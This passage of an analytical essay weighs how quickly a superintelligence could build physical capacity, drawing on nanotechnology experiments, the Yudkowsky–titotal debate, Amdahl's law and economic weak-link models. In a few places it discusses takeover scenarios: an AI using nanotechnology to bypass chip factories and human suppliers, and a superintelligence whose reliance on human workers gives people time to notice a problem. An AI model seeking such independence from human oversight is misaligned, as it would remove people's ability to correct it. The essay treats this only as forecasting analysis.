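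The results also bear on a dispute from the early 2000s. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued against Drexler that the fingers of a molecular manipulator would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of an atom. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes how to avoid part of this problem by using a different molecular tool for each job instead of one general-purpose manipulator. The 2026 tools can deliver carbon and let go of it, but each one does a single job in a setting people have prepared for it.

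Placing 18 atoms is still very far from building a nanofactory. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a structure that needs 100 steps has less than one chance in a thousand of coming out right without repairs. For even odds of completing a million steps without an error, a machine would have to average fewer than one error per million steps. Each placement also uses up a tool molecule made in a chemistry laboratory. A self-replicating system would have to make or recharge its own tools, and nobody has shown this.

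Other methods of arranging atoms are improving too. *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (Physics World, 2026) reports that researchers moved columns of atoms inside a solid crystal. The technique could be useful for quantum devices, but it alters an existing crystal and isn't a way to build a machine from raw materials.

Damian Allis, a chemist at CBN, wrote on social media that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years (Future Timeline, 2026). Drexler's first book came out 40 years before the results. People worked on small budgets for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence of how long a superintelligence would take. It does show that a correct idea about molecules can take decades to lead to a working experiment.

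### How much can an AI calculate in advance?

An AI could shorten those decades by doing more in simulation. titotal thought the gains would be limited, because the equations for the behaviour of electrons can be solved exactly only for very small systems. Chemists use approximations for larger ones, and an approximation that works for one kind of material may fail for another.

The head of a molecular nanotechnology company said in an online discussion of the same question that, with useful approximations, the computing needed for a simulation grows with at least the third or fourth power of the number of electrons. A system ten times as large therefore takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing. The most detailed simulations also have to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps.

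Protein folding faces the same difficulty, and AlphaFold got around it by learning from measured structures. An AI could do the same for mechanosynthesis if it had the data. The company head argued that little of this data exists and collecting it would take years of laboratory work, however intelligent the researcher was. He accepted that AI could speed up the design of larger, stiffer parts, for which engineers can use much simpler calculations.

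The 2026 experiments support both sides of this argument. In Cowie and colleagues' calculations, the bond that has to break is slightly stronger than the one that has to hold, at 5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single molecules). Based on those energies alone, the carbon would be expected to stay on the tool. But in the laboratory it nearly always ended up on the surface, and a more detailed simulation of the whole movement gave the same result.

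A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports very different results with the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The carbon stayed on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and the tool often pulled a silicon atom out instead. The researchers could aim for a particular arrangement for no more than about five steps in a row.

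They then used theory to design a better tool for removing silicon, predicting that replacing one germanium atom with carbon would strengthen the bond that had been breaking. After they made this change and shortened the molecule's legs, the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, including 100 at the more convenient temperature of −196°C. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. The true failure rate could still be 1% or 2%, but the result shows how much a good prediction can improve a tool. An AI that was better at theory could probably make more such predictions and need fewer attempts to test them.

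An AI that designed nanomachines would still need somewhere to test them. Blue and colleagues' experiments required a vacuum chamber, a microscope cooled with liquid helium, specially made silicon chips and molecules that chemists had synthesised for the purpose. titotal argued that an AI would have to rely on people, who work at human speed, or build an automated laboratory, which would also require people and probably take several years.

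### Would a superintelligence need diamond?

Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now said "covalently bonded", because people took the older word to mean that everything depended on building diamond. A covalent bond is a strong link between atoms that share electrons. Covalent bonds hold a protein's chain together, but much weaker forces keep the chain folded. Yudkowsky is describing machines with strong bonds throughout, which could make them much tougher than cells.

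titotal objected that every bacterium is full of covalent bonds, so the new phrase doesn't distinguish the machines from ordinary life. It also makes the research impossible to look up. And a machine often needs weak bonds, because it has to let go of what it picks up.

Another commenter pointed out that softer machines would lack the stiffness that makes diamond-like ones attractive. A stiff arm puts an atom in the same place every time. Softer machines have to rely on molecules drifting into position, so any step can fail, and the system needs ways to repair and recycle its parts, much as a living cell does. A superintelligence might find such a machine easier to make than a diamond one, but it would gain less from it.

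Yudkowsky's chain also has a chemical gap in the middle. He suggested that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, might be able to make diamond, and that evolution had never found the right combination of mutations. The blogger bhauth replied in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that the obstacle is the chemistry, because adding carbon to diamond requires extremely reactive molecules that enzymes can't keep stable. A biochemist in the comments first thought an enzyme might manage it, then agreed that it would be very hard.

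The proteins in step 4 work in water, while the 2026 microscope experiments used highly reactive molecules in an extremely cold vacuum, so the experiments don't show how an AI could get from one to the other. It would need an intermediate generation of machines that proteins could build and that could handle reactive carbon, and nobody has demonstrated one. It could instead skip the proteins and start with a microscope, but then it would depend on a well-equipped laboratory from the beginning.

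bhauth also thinks that Yudkowsky underrates biology. Spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel, and cells already use rotating motors where rotation is useful. Thin films of artificial diamond vary widely in strength, and larger pieces would be weaker. One commenter asked why an independent molecular economy would need great strength at all, since a solar collector works just as well lying on the ground.

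Living cells are the best evidence that some kind of molecular replicator is possible. titotal agreed, and gave more than a 95% chance that something more impressive than bacteria could exist, but no more than a 10% chance that it could be diamond-based. The disagreement is mostly about how long it would take to build. One commenter thought a million superintelligences with a cooperative country working for them would have about a 50% chance of building some sort of powerful nanofactory within a few years, and about a 5% chance of building a diamond-based one. titotal doubted that they could do it in a year with the resources available on Earth. Both called their numbers guesses.

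### Past failures and future researchers

The commenter mainly argued that slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence of what a much larger and more capable workforce could do. By the same reasoning, someone in 1600 could have concluded from the engineers of the day that flying machines were thousands of years away. titotal answered that "at least a hundred years" would have been a correct forecast in 1600, and that most grand ideas never work out. The commenter replied that the world economy took about 600 years to double in 1600, compared with about 20 today, so a hundred years of progress at the old pace might now take about three.

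The comparison is a good reason not to treat titotal's 60 years, which he gave only for the current rate of research, as a forecast for a world with superintelligence. But economic growth is a poor measure of how fast one technology advances. The economy has doubled about twice since Drexler's first book, and researchers needed all that time to place a few carbon atoms.

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that most tools need a few brilliant insights and also thousands of small ones, from a large community of people who build and use the tools. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video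 conferencing, but the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding within a few years.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart lacked a fast enough feedback loop, in which each improvement made the inventors better at inventing. An AI that improves its own mind would have one. A million copies of it could also form Hanson's large community. But many of the small insights about molecular tools would come only from using them, as Blue and colleagues discovered when the same tool behaved differently on two surfaces.

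Hanson's essay *Dreams of Autarky* argues that people have often expected new technology to make small groups self-sufficient, while real economies have become more interdependent. Nanotechnology would have to reverse this trend to let an AI bypass chip factories and their suppliers. A commenter on bhauth's post called that possibility central to the fast-takeoff story and said it was the claim people wanted evidence for.

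### Nanotechnology last, or living machines in between

Forethought puts nanotechnology last in the physical sequence. Large machines eventually reach a limit to how fast they can build more machines. Smaller ones can go faster, partly because an object shrunk to a thousandth of its length has a thousand times as much surface area per gram, so it can take in supplies much faster. Bacteria can double in hours, which no factory could match.

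This explains why an industrial economy would want nanotechnology, but it is just as good a reason to build nanotechnology first. The stronger argument for putting it last is that robots are much closer to working, while nobody has built a working molecular factory of any size. Nanotechnology research would also go faster in an economy that could build thousands of automated laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar say in the same note that some technologies may have to wait for an industrial explosion to provide the equipment for experiments.

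The takeoff scenarios leave open the possibility that AI develops advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion, and one author later accepted some chance that AI could skip the robot stage. To do so, a superintelligence would have to solve most of the missing steps in laboratories that already exist or that it could build in a year or two. Robot makers would also be expanding production in the meantime, so early nanotechnology is most plausible if superintelligence arrives very soon, while robots are still scarce.

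A reader of Forethought's note suggested that AI could engineer animals or other organisms to do industrial work, as a stage between robots and nanotechnology. Organisms already grow, repair themselves and reproduce without a worldwide supply chain. If 1,000 fruit flies of one milligram each doubled in number 50 times, they would contain enough living matter for 10 billion organisms of 100 kilograms. At two days per doubling, a realistic rate for fruit flies, that would take 100 days. The flies would carry specially designed DNA, then merge and transform into large "biorobots", much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

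The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the food supply. The last doubling alone would add half a billion tonnes of living matter in two days, more than the weight of everyone on Earth. Someone would have to grow and deliver the feed for it, so limited feed would slow the growth long before the 50th doubling.

The biology is also far beyond anything that exists. Caterpillars change their own bodies, but no known animal forms from millions of separate insects merging. Larger and more complex animals also generally take longer to reproduce, and it isn't clear how a biorobot would receive instructions or learn a new job. Another reader thought that designing one would take a superintelligent understanding of biology, and that by then the speed of ordinary industry would hardly matter.

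Simpler engineered organisms could be useful much sooner, because microbes already make medicines and chemicals in large tanks. They could supply some of the materials an expanding economy needs, but they can't weld a pipe or install a transformer. Even the reader who proposed biorobots expected them to start by building ordinary mines and factories, which would then make the chips, power supplies and metal robots.

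## Which steps can intelligence not hurry?

Much of the time in the physical sequence is spent waiting for concrete to set, cells to grow or a regulator to reply. Faster thinking alone doesn't shorten these waits. Even if they take up only a small part of a project today, they limit how much the whole project can speed up.

### The arithmetic of the slow part

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

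speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90 weeks of a 100-week project shrink a hundredfold and the other ten stay the same, the project takes 10.9 weeks, which is about nine times as fast. Eliminating the 90 weeks entirely would make it only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to explain why extra processors can speed up a program only by a limited amount.

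Developing a new product usually involves several slow stages. In an example with invented figures for each stage, a battery material takes ten years to get from first idea to full production.

| Stage | Months today | Months with AI | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 | 0.24 | AI does the thinking 100 times as fast |
| Laboratory tests | 24 | 6 | Fewer tests, with more of them at the same time |
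| Pilot plant | 18 | 9 | Better planning, but crews still have to build and run it |
| Approval | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
| Full production | 42 | 21 | Better planning and some robots |
| Total | 120 | about 48 | |

Making design 100 times as fast makes the whole process only 2.5 times as fast. Design now takes a week, so even an infinitely fast designer would save only one more week, while halving the approval time would save six months. Past this point, AI helps most by finding ways to shorten or avoid the other stages.

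The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that each involves a fixed amount of work, but neither has to be true. If the company builds its factory while regulators examine the product, the total drops from 48 months to 36, though the company may end up with a factory for something it can't sell. Governments took that risk with COVID-19 vaccines. AI could also choose a material that needs fewer tests, much as better research taste reduces the number of experiments in AI research.

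The formula gives the time one project takes, not the number of projects that can be finished. With enough laboratories and builders, AI could run a thousand such projects at once, but each would still take four years to deliver its product.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks what limits a task once intelligence is plentiful. He thinks extra intelligence can be useless when something else is scarce, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that is short of planes.

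The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment. He expects five things to limit it.

| Limit | Example | What intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the result of an earlier one | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
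| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Rules for clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or help set up places with simpler rules |
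| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and less as AI finds ways around them. For biology, he guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back. The same few people often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody else thought promising. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit almost any gene. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with far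 more talent.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from discoveries that people eventually made. We can learn little from it about discoveries that still require a better instrument or a long experiment. People who make several discoveries may have better laboratories as well as more skill.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, but they differ in how many experiments can follow one another. If an animal experiment takes six months, 20 can be done in a row in ten years but only two in one year, even if a million experiments run in parallel.

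Clinical trials are a harder case for him. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Drugs that work very well could get through trials much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He expects delays of about a year per drug.

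But COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching it that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. Ageing takes decades, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need a reliable early sign that a treatment for it was working. Someone would still have to show that the sign predicted how long people lived.

His five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists. He repeated his definition of powerful AI unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. A superintelligence far beyond that level might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the cells in each experiment to grow.

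### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with a different argument, which is mostly about the supply of researchers. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By one estimate, the total thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Companies use about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train their leading models. Better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after the initial training add roughly another factor of three.

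While AI does only a little research, growth in its contribution hardly affects the total. As an invented example, suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grows tenfold a year. After two years it does as much as all human researchers, and after four it does 100 times as much.

A hundred times as much thinking doesn't produce a hundred times as much progress, partly because experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect progress to speed up most in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect it to speed up less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

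Amodei expects AI to speed up biology and medicine as a whole, including new treatments, roughly tenfold. By the speed-up formula, that is possible only if no more than a tenth of the present work cannot be sped up. His forecast therefore depends on AI making most of the slow experiments unnecessary or running them in parallel, whereas the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast could come largely from other fields.

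The order of physical events in a takeoff depends on the slower fields, where someone has to build each design and see whether it works. Software and mathematics could make a century of progress while mining equipment made 20 years' worth, so average progress across all fields isn't much help in working out the order.

### Proteins that AI designs and people test

AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes this to biology's dependence on laboratory work. For example, AI can now design proteins quickly, but they are still tested in a laboratory.

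In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), the models had a success rate of 43.7% at building a protein around a fixed fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised program.

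OpenAI's partner Onava then made some of the designs and tested them. Of 322 small proteins, 35 (10.9%) attached to the molecule they were meant for. One of the five targets accounted for 18 of these successes, and another for only one. The models did much better at redesigning the loops that antibodies use to grip a target, with about 70% of 182 designs working.

The researchers had already used specialised prediction tools to choose the most promising candidates. About eight out of nine of the small proteins still failed, and the researchers needed laboratory tests to find out which ones.

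Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports higher success rates, though for different targets. Claude models produced working proteins for 14 of 15 targets, a job that used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of the designs attached to their targets, compared with the usual 10% to 15%.

The failures were hard to predict. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that none of 90 designs for one unusually smooth protein was confirmed to work. On another target, the weaker of two Claude models succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic wasn't sure why.

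At OpenAI's success rate, a laboratory has to test about nine small proteins to find one that attaches, compared with three to five at Anthropic's. Laboratories can test many designs at once, so the higher rate mainly saves money and materials and doesn't shorten the test.

Getting a protein to attach to its target is also only an early stage in making a drug. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to find out whether the protein leaves other molecules alone, stays stable, has the right biological effect and is safe. If design takes three months of a ten-year programme, doing it instantly shortens the programme by less than 3%. Better designs could help more by failing less often in later stages. If twice as many candidates got through clinical trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, but each drug would still take as long to reach patients.

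### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks weak links because a shortage of one can hold back the rest, as in Epoch AI's *GATE*. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

They first ask what happens if AI does some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes:

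output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the American economy. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by only 18%. Infinitely good software, which accounts for about 2% of the economy, would add less than 1%.

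These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, perfect cognitive work raises output by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples it.

They also depend on the amount of every other task staying the same. In Binder's town example, however, the workers whom robots replace move to the one task in 20 that still needs people, and output can grow twentyfold.

The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose that 20 tasks start with equal numbers of workers and that machines take over 19 of them without limit. The weak-link equation then gives these results:

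| How well tasks can replace one another | Workers stay where they are | Freed workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | No gain | 20 times the output |
| A little (elasticity 0.3) | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The strictest weak-link model therefore predicts Binder's twentyfold growth once people change jobs. In the cognitive example, if the freed office workers doubled the supply of manual labour, output would rise by about half instead of 18%, even without extra machines.

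Jones and Tonetti forecast growth with a separate simulation, in which workers do move to the remaining tasks. Binder's reply is a good objection to the figure of 18%, but not to the slow growth in the simulation, which depends mostly on how quickly machines take over new tasks.

To estimate the speed of past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved but never taken over any new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

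They then simulate two futures, in which automation also speeds up research:

- **AI continues the pattern of private business.** Growth rises slowly, reaching 2.5% a year in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
- **AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

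Income will not really become infinite, and a result like this shows only that the equations stop working. Even if the whole economy automates like the computer industry, removing the weak links takes a strikingly long time, about 40 years.

The weakest part of the study is ChatGPT's estimate of past automation. In private business, machines appear to have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

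The simulation also starts from historical rates of automation. Each year, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. Takeoff scenarios assume something like AI taking over 90% of the remaining tasks within five years, a rate of about 46% a year, which is more than ten times the computer industry's. The simulation shows that explosive growth would be slow to arrive if automation started at historical rates, but it can't show that AI will automate tasks at those rates.

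The kind of task left also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include looking after a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring is much like the work that mines and factories need. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but he measures physical output, and steel production doesn't depend on those services. National income could therefore grow fairly slowly while industrial output doubled every year.

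Binder's argument works best when progress is slow because there are too few workers. It doesn't work when a step requires waiting, because twenty times as many doctors can't finish a six-month trial in nine days.

### Permission, habit and rivalry

Organisations also take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

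If they are right, the cognitive sequence could get far ahead of the physical one. An AI company can start using a better model in its own research the day training finishes. A power company that wants AI to run its network has to retrain staff, satisfy its insurers and settle who is responsible when something fails.

Official schedules add delays even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an American advisory committee met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. The regulator normally has to give at least 15 days' notice of such a meeting. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as much progress would happen during that month as happens in ten months today. They compare this to a world where technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

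The main reply is that competition will shorten these delays. Binder expects American states to put pressure on one another as countries do, with investors building in neighboring states if one state bans the robots. He also expects AI to spread more like newly hired skilled workers than like cars or trains, because it can do existing jobs without a new network comparable to roads or railways. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

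A few years of slow adoption can change the order of events, though Binder's view that they hardly matter is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will eventually happen. In *AI 2027*, a three-year wait for factory permits would leave a superintelligence dependent on human workers for much longer and give people more time to notice a problem and respond.

Competition also affects some delays more than others. Rivalry between companies pushes them to retrain staff and reorganise quickly, but it can't make officials issue permits. Rivalry between states can lead governments to issue them faster, as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. Governments would probably find it easier to speed up permits for factories than approvals for medicines, because a steel mill can open wherever the rules are loosest and sell its steel abroad, while a new drug generally needs approval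 wherever patients will take it.
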